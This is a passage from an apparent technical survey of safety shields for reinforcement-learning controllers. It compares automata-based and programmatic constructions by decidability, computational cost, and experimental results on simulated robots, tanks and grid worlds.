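They illustrate the difficulty with an agent on a line, whose action $a$ moves it from $x$ to $x + a$. After visiting a region, the agent must stay out of it for the next $i$ steps. The natural formula for this movement sets $x$ equal to the previous position plus the previous action. But a formula that can refer to previous numbers has unlimited memory, and no algorithm can decide realizability for all such formulas.

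Kim and colleagues avoid referring to numbers from the previous step by describing the motion one step in advance. For each of finitely many regions $r$, they write that if $x + a$ lies in $r$ now, then $x$ lies in $r$ at the next step, so only the name of the region carries over. They prove that realizability is decidable for every formula that can be rewritten this way, which they call the anticipation fragment. The result assumes deterministic dynamics, which the tank does not have.

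The main test uses a simulated robot that must reach a target without a map. It senses obstacles through 23 distance readings, and its two actions, a turn and a forward or backward movement, take continuous values. The collision rule forbids a right turn if any reading is below that sensor's threshold, and likewise for left turns. It also limits each movement to the free distance ahead or behind. The simulated robot can stop at once, so looking one step ahead is enough.

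A robot that only avoids collisions may swing back and forth in front of an obstacle until time runs out. Kim and colleagues therefore add a loop rule. The shield stores recent positions, headings and actions, rounded to a grid, and prevents the robot from repeating a stored action in the same place. This safety rule helps the robot eventually reach its target but does not guarantee that it will.

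The loop rule can also forbid too much. With 3 grid cells for actions and 100 stored steps, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test runs. With 30 cells and the same number of stored steps, this never happened in 500 runs, but the realizability check showed that it was still possible. The remaining experiments used a setting that had passed the check.

They then shielded five policies. Two were fully trained, two came from an earlier stage of training, and one was a trained policy without its distance readings. The table gives success and collision rates, averaged over five sets of 100 runs.

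| Policy | No shield | Collision rule | Collision and loop rules | Both rules, closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained A | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Fully trained B | 88%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Partly trained A | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| Partly trained B | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| No distance readings | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

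The collision rule barely hurt the performance of the four policies with sensors. The loop rule then raised their success rates by 2 or 3 percentage points. That is about as much as the results varied between sets of runs, though the rates rose every time. The policy without readings gained far more, especially when the shield chose the safe turn closest to the proposed one. Its remaining collisions were with obstacles that the shield's sensors missed, and Kim and colleagues write that more sensors would prevent them.

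In the second test, four agents had to cross a shared space and keep a minimum distance from each other. Their training had not covered collision avoidance. Without a shield, the four sets of policies collided in 35% to 49% of runs and succeeded in 53% to 66%. With a shield, they never collided and succeeded in 93% to 97%. The shield had access to the full state in this test, so it could detect every obstacle.

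Kim and colleagues describe the time needed to compute a replacement action as an open problem for real-time use. Their check is also stricter than necessary, because it requires a permitted action even in states the shielded robot can never reach. With a winning region or an inductive invariant, only the states it contains need a permitted action.

### When no shield exists

A small change can make a specification impossible to meet, such as replacing $y \le x$ with $y < x$ in the integer example above. The environment can then pick 9 followed by 10, and at the second step the controller needs an integer strictly between 9 and 10. The same specification is realizable over the real numbers, since 9.5 is always a good answer.

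*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find such sequences automatically. The method writes out $k$ copies of the specification, one for each step, and asks a solver whether

$$\text{there are } x_1, \dots, x_k \text{ such that every choice of } y_1, \dots, y_k \text{ breaks the specification.}$$

The search starts with $k = 1$ and increases $k$ until the solver finds an answer or $k$ reaches a limit. The result is a short list of numbers, which is much easier to read than a complete strategy for the environment.

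Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the controller. The solver then has to choose $x_2$ after $y_1$, $x_3$ after $y_2$, and so on. Every unrealizable safety specification has an explanation of this kind with finitely many steps. Reacting can also shorten the explanation. In one example, a fixed sequence needs four steps to force a violation, while an environment that reacts needs only two.

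Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues show how a designer might use both forms of explanation for a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. A fixed sequence of gusts that pushes the drone into an obstacle, whatever the drone does, suggests that the model allows wind that is too strong. A reactive explanation, in which the wind reverses just after the drone recovers, suggests that the model allows unrealistically sudden changes. The designer can then restrict the wind in the model, provided that the real wind stays within the same limits.

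Fixed sequences are much faster to find than reactive explanations. On 16 versions of industrial specifications, the faster method for fixed sequences searched up to 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, plus 3 to 7 seconds of preparation. Searches for reactive explanations took about 6 to 90 minutes for up to 10 steps, and only half of the searches of up to 20 steps finished.

### How much of the difference is inherent

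The two constructions treat rules about history differently mostly because of how the first papers set them up. Zhu and colleagues specified safety as a set of unsafe states, but their proof allows a state to include an automaton's memory. Alshiekh and colleagues used finite labels, which can also stand for arithmetic constraints. The difficulty with "eventually" rules is inherent and affects both constructions equally, because both block actions one at a time.

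Programs can enforce some rules exactly that finite automata can only approximate. Suppose the valve may open at most once a minute on average, counted from the start. If it has stayed closed for an hour, it has 60 openings in reserve, and the reserve can grow without limit, so no finite automaton can track it exactly. A program needs only one extra variable, which rises by $1/60$ each second, falls by 1 at each opening and must never become negative. A finite automaton could cap the reserve at 100 openings, which would be sound but stricter than the rule.

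Finite games also have the advantage that their algorithm always ends with either a shield or a proof that none exists for the model. No algorithm can do this for every specification that carries numbers freely from one step to the next. Maderbacher and Bloem, like Zhu and colleagues, accept that their search may never end, while Kim and colleagues restrict the formulas so that the check always finishes.

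## Proofs: how the cost of each construction grows

A safety game on a finite model always has an answer, but computing it may take too much time or memory. The time and memory needed depend mostly on the number of state variables, growing exponentially for a grid but only polynomially for a certificate of fixed degree. This favours the programmatic construction, although several other factors can narrow or reverse its advantage.

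### Linear time on a very large game

The deletion algorithm takes time proportional to the number of transitions. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (not the Zhu and colleagues who introduced programmatic shields) reach the same bound in another way in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017). They translate the game into rules such as "if every reply to this move loses, then the move loses", and prove that the controller can win exactly when the rules do not imply that the initial state is losing. A standard procedure processes such rules in linear time.

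A linear-time algorithm is fast only if the game is small. A grid that divides each of $n$ variables into $k$ intervals has $k^n$ cells, so ten intervals per variable give 10,000 cells for four variables and $10^{16}$ for 16. With 16 variables, storing one bit per cell to record whether the controller can win from it would take 1.25 petabytes, and a computer that processed a billion cells per second would need almost four months for a single pass. Halving the width of the cells in every dimension would multiply their number by $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

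The number of transitions per cell also grows. In the one-variable system above, a cell of width 0.5 has two or three successors under each action. With 16 independent copies of that system, each cell would have between 65,536 and 43 million successors under each combination of actions.

Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. If each variable is divided into ten cells, nine variables give a billion states.

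### From a formula to an automaton

The specification automaton multiplies the size of the game, and it can grow even faster than a grid. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, consider the automaton that detects every violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. For a safety formula of length $m$, they prove that its size is at most

$$2^{2^{O(m)}}, \quad \text{and for some formulas at least} \quad 2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{m})}}.$$

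Here $O(m)$ stands for at most a constant times $m$, and $\Omega(\sqrt m)$ for at least a constant times $\sqrt m$.

The upper bound combines two exponential steps. The first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. Its size is exponential in $m$. The second step makes this automaton deterministic by tracking the set of all states it could be in. An automaton with $N$ states has $2^N$ such sets.

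For the lower bound, suppose a system emits codes of $b$ bits until an alarm sounds, and the first code after the alarm must be one that has not appeared before. A formula whose length is proportional to $b^2$ can express this rule. An automaton that checks it must track which of the $2^b$ codes have already appeared. There are $2^{2^b}$ possible sets of such codes, which is 256 for three-bit codes and more than 4 billion for five-bit codes.

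An automaton that may guess can be much smaller than a deterministic one, but a shield generally can't use it, because the right guess may depend on events that haven't happened yet. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) studies automata whose guesses never require knowledge of the future, which makes them usable in games. Even these can need doubly exponential size, including for rules where whether a run satisfies the rule is always decided after finitely many steps.

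Practical rules can be far from this worst case. The tank's three-second valve rule needs six safe states, and the same rule for $k$ seconds needs $2k$, so a one-minute version would need only 120.

### Solving a game without listing its states

A program can also describe sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) bounds the size of such a description of the safety automaton by $2^m$. One true-or-false variable per state of the guessing automaton is enough to represent all its sets of states.

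Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues run the deletion algorithm on descriptions of this kind. They store each set $W_k$ as a binary decision diagram, a compact flow chart that tests one true-or-false variable at a time. They update the whole set at once. The algorithm is no longer linear, but it doesn't need the full list of states.

The saving can be very large. For 16 copies of the one-variable system with 24 cells each, the full grid has about $10^{22}$ cells, but the winning region is simply $-4.5 \le x_i < 4.5$ for every $i$. The diagram may still grow exponentially when variables interact in more complicated ways.

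### Counting coefficients

A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has one coefficient for each product of variables of degree at most $d$, which makes

$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

coefficients in total. To test whether it is a sum of squares, the solver looks for a positive semidefinite matrix $Q$ with one row for each product of degree at most $d/2$. As Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017) explain in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, its side is therefore

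$$\binom{n+d/2}{d/2}.$$

| Variables | Grid cells, ten per variable | Degree 4: coefficients | Degree 4: matrix side | Degree 8: coefficients | Degree 8: matrix side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 15 | 6 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 70 | 15 | 495 | 70 |
| 8 | $10^8$ | 495 | 45 | 12,870 | 495 |
| 16 | $10^{16}$ | 4,845 | 153 | 735,471 | 4,845 |

With two variables, the grid is small enough that these counts hardly matter. Going from 8 to 16 variables multiplies the number of grid cells by 100 million, but the side length of the degree-4 matrix by only 3.4.

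Each row of the matrix takes far more computation than a cell, though. The running time of standard solvers grows like $s^{6.5}$ for a matrix of side $s$, according to *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (2025). At that rate, going from 8 to 16 variables at degree 4 multiplies the work by about 2,800, and going from degree 4 to degree 8 with 16 variables multiplies it by more than five billion. In a 16-variable test by Zhu and colleagues, a search at degree 8 found no adequate invariant within two hours.

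Ahmadi, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Efficiency and Scalability of Sum of Squares Optimization*, timed a standard solver on random polynomials of degree 4. It took 54 seconds with 14 variables and 30 minutes with 20, so the time grew roughly as $s^{5.4}$. A solver that exploits the many zeros in the equations took 2.4 seconds with 20 variables, but its answers were less accurate. In a safety proof, a slightly wrong matrix may not prove anything.

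Ahmadi and Majumdar offer a different compromise: faster tests that miss some polynomials that are sums of squares. The simplest requires every diagonal entry of $Q$ to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Linear programming can handle this condition, and it is much faster than semidefinite programming.

The matrix sides in the table also assume linear equations of motion. The non-increase condition contains $E(s')$, so if $s'$ has cubic terms, as it does for the Duffing oscillator, a certificate of degree 4 leads to a condition of degree up to 12. With 16 variables, the matrix then has a side of 74,613 instead of 153.

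### Higher dimensions may need higher degrees

Comparing a fixed degree with a fixed number of cells favours polynomials in another way, because a larger system may need a higher degree. For 16 independent copies of the one-variable system, the largest controlled invariant set is a 16-dimensional cube with sides of length 9. A single quadratic can fill 79% of the corresponding set in two dimensions but less than four millionths of this cube, because most of the cube's volume is near its corners, where an ellipsoid doesn't reach.

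A certificate of degree 8 does much better. With a gain of about 0.233 in every copy,

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{16} x_i^8 - 4.29^8$$

describes a valid invariant that fills about 9% of the cube. But if the degree has to rise in step with the number of variables, the number of coefficients also grows exponentially. With 16 variables and degree 16, there are about 601 million.

In this example, neither construction has to be that large. Sixteen separate games need only 384 cells in total, and 16 separate quadratics cover the whole cube. Real systems rarely split into fully independent parts, but each variable often interacts directly with only a few others. Ahmadi and colleagues describe how to replace the large matrix with several small ones in such cases. At degree 4, a group of four variables needs a 15-by-15 matrix.

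A designer can also leave out variables that don't affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, whose shield can ignore the temperature and the location of the drone's goal. If only four of 16 variables matter, a grid with ten cells per variable shrinks from $10^{16}$ cells to 10,000. Alshiekh and colleagues list this as an advantage of their shields, but a programmatic shield could use the same reduced model.

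Sometimes a designer can leave out only a few of a system's variables. The largest system that Zhu and colleagues tested has 18 variables, 16 of which belong to a filter that smooths a signal. The safety specification limits the filter's output, so the designer can't simply ignore the filter's internal state.

### Knowing when to stop

The deletion algorithm always finishes, and it can stop early if it deletes the initial state.

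The search for a polynomial may never finish, because for some safe systems, such as the rotating point, no degree is enough. Choosing too low a degree can also waste a lot of time. In one of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum tests, the search found nothing within two hours at degree 2 but succeeded in 23 seconds at degree 4.

For systems with real-valued states, the difference is smaller than it looks. A controller that loses the game on one grid may still win on a finer one, so the designer again faces an open-ended search. Each time the cell width is halved, the number of cells grows by a factor of $2^n$. The search may never succeed, even when the real system is safe. In the one-variable system, the quadratic certificate for gain $2/9$ includes the safe starting point $x = 4.5$, but every grid of half-open cells excludes it, because the cell containing that point also contains slightly larger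 values.

The programmatic construction must also repeat its work for each piece of the program. Eleven of the 15 programs in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment had a single piece, and none had more than four, but in principle the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each invariant covered only half the width of the initial box in every direction, 16 variables would require at least 65,536 pieces.

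The table leaves out two steps that also take computation. The loop ends only when no initial state lies outside all the stored invariants, and checking this is NP-hard in general. The loop must also run simulations to fit each program to the network. On their simpler benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that querying the network took most of the time needed to build the shield.

### The cost of each decision

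Once built, an automata-based shield can be stored as a table with one bit per action for each cell. At run time, the shield finds the current cell and reads its bits. For the tank, 602 states and two actions require about 150 bytes. A larger table takes hardly any longer to read, but it may not fit in memory. A tree or decision diagram can save space by merging cells that have the same answer. If four bits encode each of 16 variables, a binary decision diagram needs at most 64 tests to reach an answer.

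A programmatic shield predicts the next state, then evaluates a polynomial for each piece until it finds an invariant that contains the prediction. With 16 variables and degree 4, each polynomial has up to 4,845 terms and takes up about 39 kilobytes. At a billion operations per second, evaluating it takes on the order of ten microseconds. A polynomial of degree 8 takes up about 6 megabytes and takes about a millisecond to evaluate. The controllers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments act every 0.01 seconds, so a fast processor has enough time to evaluate either polynomial.

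Disturbances make the check harder because the shield must then consider every possible next state. If these states form a box and $E$ is convex, $E$ reaches its maximum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. But 16 independent disturbances produce 65,536 corners, and evaluating 4,845 terms at each would take at least 0.3 seconds. The shield would need a quicker upper bound on $E$, which might make it reject some safe actions. For an automata-based shield, the disturbances are already part of the game, so they don't slow the lookup.

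## Experiments with automata-based shields

The first automata-based shields for learned policies took seconds to compute because their designers had already reduced each system to a small finite model by hand. Later tools start from a continuous system and build the finite model automatically, often by simulation. They can handle models with millions of cells, but simulations may miss transitions that the system can make. If they do, a safety proof for the model does not guarantee that the system is safe.

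### Small games with hand-made models

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method in four simulated settings, including the hot-water tank. The grid world had two versions.

| System | What the shield prevented | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 by 9 grid | Hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15 by 9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
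| Car driving around a block | Hitting walls | 2 seconds |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen, surfacing too early without divers | Not reported |
| Hot-water tank | Overflowing, running dry, changing the valve too early | Under 1 second |

The robots had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Only robots without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. Some of that speed came from extra updates, because when the shield rejected an action, the robot learned from both the rejected action and the executed one. A robot that submitted a ranked list of three actions could make up to four updates in one step. On the larger grid, the only robot that found the best route submitted such lists and received no penalty for rejected actions.

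The car moves 3 pixels and can turn at most 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs 12 steps and about 23 pixels of room to turn parallel to a wall straight ahead. Its shield's only input is which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In *Seaquest*, the policy received only screen images, but the shield's inputs came directly from the simulator and included the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shield prevented every violation and didn't change the policy's performance. In the tank, two standard learning algorithms found an optimal policy both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

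The method takes the finite model as an input, so someone has to write it. The model was exact for the grid worlds but simplified the car's continuous motion. Alshiekh and colleagues give no proof that the simplified model covers everything the car can do. They call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach.

### Games built from simulations

Brorholt and colleagues removed most of this manual work in 2023. Their method handles hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. One example is a bouncing ball that loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball downwards, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball must never come to rest.

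The method divides heights and velocities into a grid, as in the earlier one-variable example. The next step is to find which cells the ball can reach from each cell within 0.1 seconds. No algorithm can do this for every hybrid system, so Brorholt and colleagues estimate the answer by simulation. They cover each cell with a grid of evenly spaced points, $n$ along each dimension, simulate the system from each point, and record where the runs end. With two variables and $n = 4$, that makes 16 simulations per cell and action. If the system behaves randomly, they also sample the possible random values, or use the worst value if they know it. They then solve an ordinary safety game on the recorded transitions to get the shield.

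If the simulations miss a cell that the system could reach, the game lacks that successor, which can invalidate the proof. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the finished shields statistically. They ran each shield a million times with an agent that picked actions at random, because a trained policy might rarely propose anything unsafe.

With 900,000 cells and $n = 2$, the tests found a run in which the ball came to rest. With $n = 4$ they found none, and the shield took just over two minutes to compute.

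For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also built the game with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. As mentioned earlier, this took 41 hours on 3.6 million cells, while sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid with $n = 4$. The two shields largely agree, though the JuliaReach shield is slightly stricter, and only it has a proof for the continuous model. That proof was hard to get. With time steps of 0.002 seconds instead of 0.001, JuliaReach ran for more than 24 hours and then classed the initial state as unsafe.

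The sampled method also worked on three larger problems:

| System | Cells | Time with $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 1.5 million | 36 minutes |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 5 hours 23 minutes |

None of these shields failed in testing. At 99% confidence, each is safe in at least 99.9995% of runs with the random agent. This is strong evidence about typical behaviour, but it does not prove that the shields are always safe.

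The tests can miss gaps in the game's transitions, as a coarser grid for the voltage converter shows. On about 310,000 cells, $n = 2$ produced a shield in 41 seconds, and no test run failed. With $n = 3$ or $n = 4$, the game on the same grid had no winning strategy from the initial state. The additional samples had revealed more transitions, and the first shield existed only because its game lacked them. The converter may well have been safe under that shield, since a grid also contains spurious transitions, but the game was not evidence of that.

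The experiments also compared policies trained under a shield with policies that received one only after training. In the car-following task, where the car should stay close behind the car ahead without crashing, a policy trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for a policy shielded only after training. Choosing the replacement actions to minimize cost lowered the latter cost only to 10,768 and raised the number of interventions by 29%. The policy trained without a shield had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked. Penalizing violations made unshielded policies safer but did not guarantee safety.

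### Fewer cells through better coordinates

A year later, Brorholt and colleagues reduced the number of cells by choosing coordinates that suit the motion. Their example of a point that circles an obstacle, described above, is the simplest case. For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy. For a ball of mass 1 at height $p$ with velocity $v$, this is

$$E_m = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

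While the ball is in the air and nobody hits it, its height and velocity change but its energy does not. The ball therefore moves along the grid lines instead of across them, and each cell has fewer successors.

| System | Original grid | Transformed grid |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 cells, 19 minutes | 650 cells, 1.3 seconds |
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 cells, 2 minutes 41 seconds | 27,300 cells, 10 seconds |
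| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 cells, 0.5 seconds | 400 cells, 0.2 seconds |

With energy and height as coordinates, the algorithm deleted every cell. These coordinates don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling. Velocity gives the ball's direction, and together with energy it also determines the height.

For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues did not know of a quantity that stays constant, so they derived a transformation from the game. They ran the deletion algorithm for only three rounds on a grid of 400 cells, fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the remaining region, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. Solving the game fully on the original grid would have deleted every cell.

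The better grid can also leave the policy more freedom. The satellite earns a reward for each destination it visits. A policy trained under the transformed shield scored 1.50, compared with 1.12 for an unshielded policy and 0.79 for one trained under the original shield. The original shield wrongly blocked a large area around the central obstacle, where flying straight ahead was safe.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that changing coordinates preserves soundness if the game contains every transition of the transformed system. In their experiments, they estimated the transitions by sampling, so these shields also depend on simulations.

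The computation can be reduced in a different way when the specification limits speed, acceleration or jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Cano and colleagues express such limits in terms of recent positions. A jerk limit involves four positions in a row, so the obvious game has one state for every possible sequence of four. They show that sequences of three are enough, because the shield checks the fourth position before the system moves there. With 100 positions, this reduces the number of full-length sequences from 100 million to 1 million. If there is also a speed limit, their iterative method first solves the game for that limit, then ignores every longer sequence that contains a losing shorter one. They report that both methods substantially reduce the computation. Their proofs apply to the finite grid of positions, and carry over to a continuous vehicle only if the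 grid's transitions cover its motion.

### Uppaal Coshy

In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues turned the sampling method into a tool called Uppaal Coshy. It is part of Uppaal, an established program for modelling and verifying timed systems. The user supplies a model, a safety specification, and the range and number of cells for each variable. The tool then works in four steps.

1. It divides the state space into cells and marks a cell as unsafe if any of its sample points violates the specification.
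2. It simulates each action from each sample point until the controller has its next choice, and records the cell in which the run ends.
3. It solves the resulting safety game.
4. A separate program merges cells into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree.

The second step handles randomness differently from the 2023 method. Coshy accepts almost any model that Uppaal can simulate, including models that call other software, so it has no general way to find the worst random outcome. Instead, it repeats each simulation $m$ times with fresh random values. A system with two variables, $n = 4$ and $m = 20$ requires 320 simulations per cell and action. An outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each simulation has about a 73% chance of not appearing in any of the 320.

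The user also has to decide how the tool treats states outside the grid, such as a ball moving faster than the chosen range of velocities. The tool can treat these states as safe, treat them as unsafe, or take samples there to decide. By default it stops with an error. Treating outside states as unsafe gives a stricter shield, which stops the player from hitting a ball that is already moving very fast.

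The user can also leave variables out of the grid. The tool then sets each omitted variable to its initial value in every simulation. This is harmless for a variable that only counts costs, but the shield may be unsound if an omitted variable affects the motion.

### Compressing a shield into a decision tree

A shield with a million cells takes up a lot of memory on a small embedded device, but neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so they can be merged. Coshy's compression program, CAAP, starts with one cell and extends it in one dimension at a time into a larger box. An extension is valid only if every cell in the box allows the same actions, the box doesn't overlap a finished one, and it doesn't cut another region into pieces that are no longer boxes. When the box can't grow, the program starts on another cell.

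| System | Main variables | Cells | Time to compute the shield | Boxes after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Height, velocity, whether the ball has stopped | 1,430,000 | 218 seconds | 2,972 | 53 seconds |
| Voltage converter | Voltage, current | 136,800 | 1,430 seconds | 571 | 21 seconds |
| Random walk | Distance, time | 40,000 | 82 seconds | 60 | 1.5 seconds |
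| Water tank | Water level | 168 | 0.1 seconds | 24 | 0.1 seconds |

In the random walk, a player must cover a distance before time runs out, choosing between fast steps with a high penalty and slow steps with a low one. The number of regions fell by a factor of about 670 for the random walk, 480 for the ball, 240 for the converter and 7 for the tank. Half of the ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, which makes them easy to merge. The merging procedure is greedy, so it may not find the smallest possible set of boxes.

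The merged shield allows the same actions in every state as the original, so it is just as safe and permissive. Better coordinates reduce the size further. With energy instead of height as a coordinate for the ball, Coshy needed 5 seconds and 1,300 cells, which merging reduced to 79 boxes.

None of the four shields failed in 10,000 test runs. At 99% confidence, the risk of failure per run is therefore below about 0.05%, though Brorholt and colleagues give a more cautious limit of 0.53% for the set. They also trained a policy to keep the ball in play with as few hits as possible. Without a shield or a penalty for failure, the policy learned never to hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 runs. With the compressed shield, the policy hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never came to rest.

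### When the automaton becomes a program

Each branching point in the decision tree compares one state variable with a constant, and each leaf lists the allowed actions. The one-variable system from the section on abstraction is small enough to write out in full. Its 24-cell game has 18 winning cells between $-4.5$ and $4.5$. Merging the cells that allow the same actions leaves five intervals:

$$
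\text{allowed actions} =
\begin{cases}
\{1\} & \text{if } x < -3.5,\\
\{0, 1\} & \text{if } -3.5 \le x < -2.5,\\
\{-1, 0, 1\} & \text{if } -2.5 \le x < 2.5,\\
\{-1, 0\} & \text{if } 2.5 \le x < 3.5,\\
\{-1\} & \text{if } x \ge 3.5.
\end{cases}
$$

This is a program with four threshold tests on a real variable. If the system starts between $-4.5$ and $4.5$, the program needs no tests at those bounds, because the shield keeps the system between them. The range from $-4.5$ up to $4.5$ is an inductive invariant of any controller that follows the program. A reader could check the proof from these five lines and the invariant alone, without knowing that they came from a game.

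The form of the finished shield therefore no longer separates the two constructions. Zhu and colleagues' shields for the oscillator and the quadcopter test polynomials and output linear functions of the state, while a tree tests single variables and outputs a list of actions. Both are short programs over real-valued states. (Shields built from LTL modulo theories blur the line in another way, since they solve a finite game but output real numbers.)

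The constructions still differ in how they find the program. The five-line program above has as strong a proof as Zhu and colleagues' programs, because its game includes every possible transition. Coshy's trees have the same form but have no such proof, because Coshy estimates the transitions by sampling.

### Specifications that change at runtime

All of these shields have a fixed specification, but a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds states it must avoid. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute part of the shield in advance and finish it while the robot is running.

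The experiments with automata-based shields divide the robot's field of view into cells and use one precomputed shield for each cell that an obstacle might occupy. The coarsest grid requires 400 shields. Computing a separate shield for every combination of occupied cells would require $2^{400}$ shields on that grid.

When the robot detects obstacles, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This step keeps every action of any controller that avoids all the obstacles. Such a controller also avoids each obstacle separately, so each maximally permissive shield allows all of its actions.

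The combined shield may still leave some states with no allowed action. In a narrow passage, the shield for an obstacle on the left may allow only right turns, and the shield for an obstacle on the right only left turns. The program deletes every state where the shields have no allowed action in common, then continues with the usual deletion algorithm. This is faster than solving the new game from scratch because the program can ignore transitions the separate shields already blocked. The result is the maximally permissive shield for the combined specification on that grid.

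An obstacle may also lie just outside the robot's field of view. The shield treats everything beyond that field as unsafe, so it allows only movements after which the robot can stay within the currently visible area. The field of view shifts at the next step, and the new shield may have no safe action for the robot's position. If so, the old shield stays in use until a new one covers the robot's state. Corsi and colleagues prove that this handover is safe and always leaves an action available, as long as the obstacles don't move.

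The experiments used a simulated vehicle described by two position coordinates and a heading, with small disturbances in all three variables. The advance computation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Over 70 random navigation problems per grid, updates averaged between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. This was up to five times faster than solving each game from scratch, with the largest gains on the finest grid.

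Corsi and colleagues use the inclusion condition for sound grids instead of sampling, so their proof for these shields holds for a system with continuous states. The proof applies to a model that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. In each step, the vehicle moves at most 0.04 units plus the disturbance, which is less than the width of a cell.

Most of the updates would be too slow for a robot that must act every 0.1 seconds. The robot could in principle keep using the old shield during an update, since that shield keeps it safe while the obstacles stand still. In some simulations the robot also got stuck, which a safety specification doesn't forbid.

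*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that adapts when an assumption about the environment stops being true. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL in which the designer lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees the system must provide if they hold. When the environment violates an assumption, a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the specification just enough to make it realizable again, and an ordinary solver computes a new shield. In tests on *Seaquest* and a standard mine-pump problem, policies with this shield satisfied the specification and earned nearly optimal rewards as the environment changed.

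### TempestPy

Until recently, training a policy under a shield required a lot of connecting code. Tempest, which computes shields for probabilistic systems, ran mainly from the command line, while most reinforcement learning software uses Python. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer presented TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

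The user supplies a finite model, a safety specification and a risk threshold $\delta$. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the library computes

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s'),$$

where $r(s')$ is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above $\delta$. If that would leave no action, a pre-shield allows only the least risky ones. The library computes the risks once before training, so changing the threshold doesn't require a new calculation.

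The user can treat any other agents as opponents. The model then becomes a game with opponents and chance, and $r(s')$ is the lowest risk that the policy can guarantee against them. Pranger and Könighofer added sound algorithms for such games, so that the computed risks are reliable enough for a guarantee.

The library also includes MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile agents. MiniGridSafe generates the finite model from the environment's definition, so the user doesn't have to write it by hand. For any other environment, the user still has to write the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states.

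Pranger and Könighofer trained policies in two of these grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In one, the policy had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded policies earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded policy eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

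The few accidents are consistent with the guarantee, because the threshold limits only the risk of each action, calculated as if the policy took the safest actions afterwards. With 100 independent risks of 1% each, the chance of at least one accident is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

In the other grid world, the policy had to avoid a patrolling agent. The threshold was zero and the patrol was an opponent in the model, so the shield was a worst-case one like that of Alshiekh and colleagues. The shielded policy quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the patrol, while the unshielded policy never learned to avoid it effectively.

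TempestPy's guarantees apply to finite models. In the MiniGridSafe worlds, the model matches the whole environment by construction, but a user with a continuous system would need to prove separately that the finite model covers the system's real motion. The library also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods.

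## Experiments with programmatic shields and tests against other shields

Zhu and colleagues built programmatic shields for systems with up to 18 real-valued variables, far more than the grids in the previous section had. Shi and colleagues mention a later method that handles hundreds of variables, but they write that its shields occasionally let unsafe commands through. Most experiments with programmatic shields compare a shield with an unshielded policy or with another shield that relies on a fallback controller. No one appears to have published an experiment with both a programmatic and an automata-based shield for the same task.

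### Fifteen systems with 2 to 18 variables

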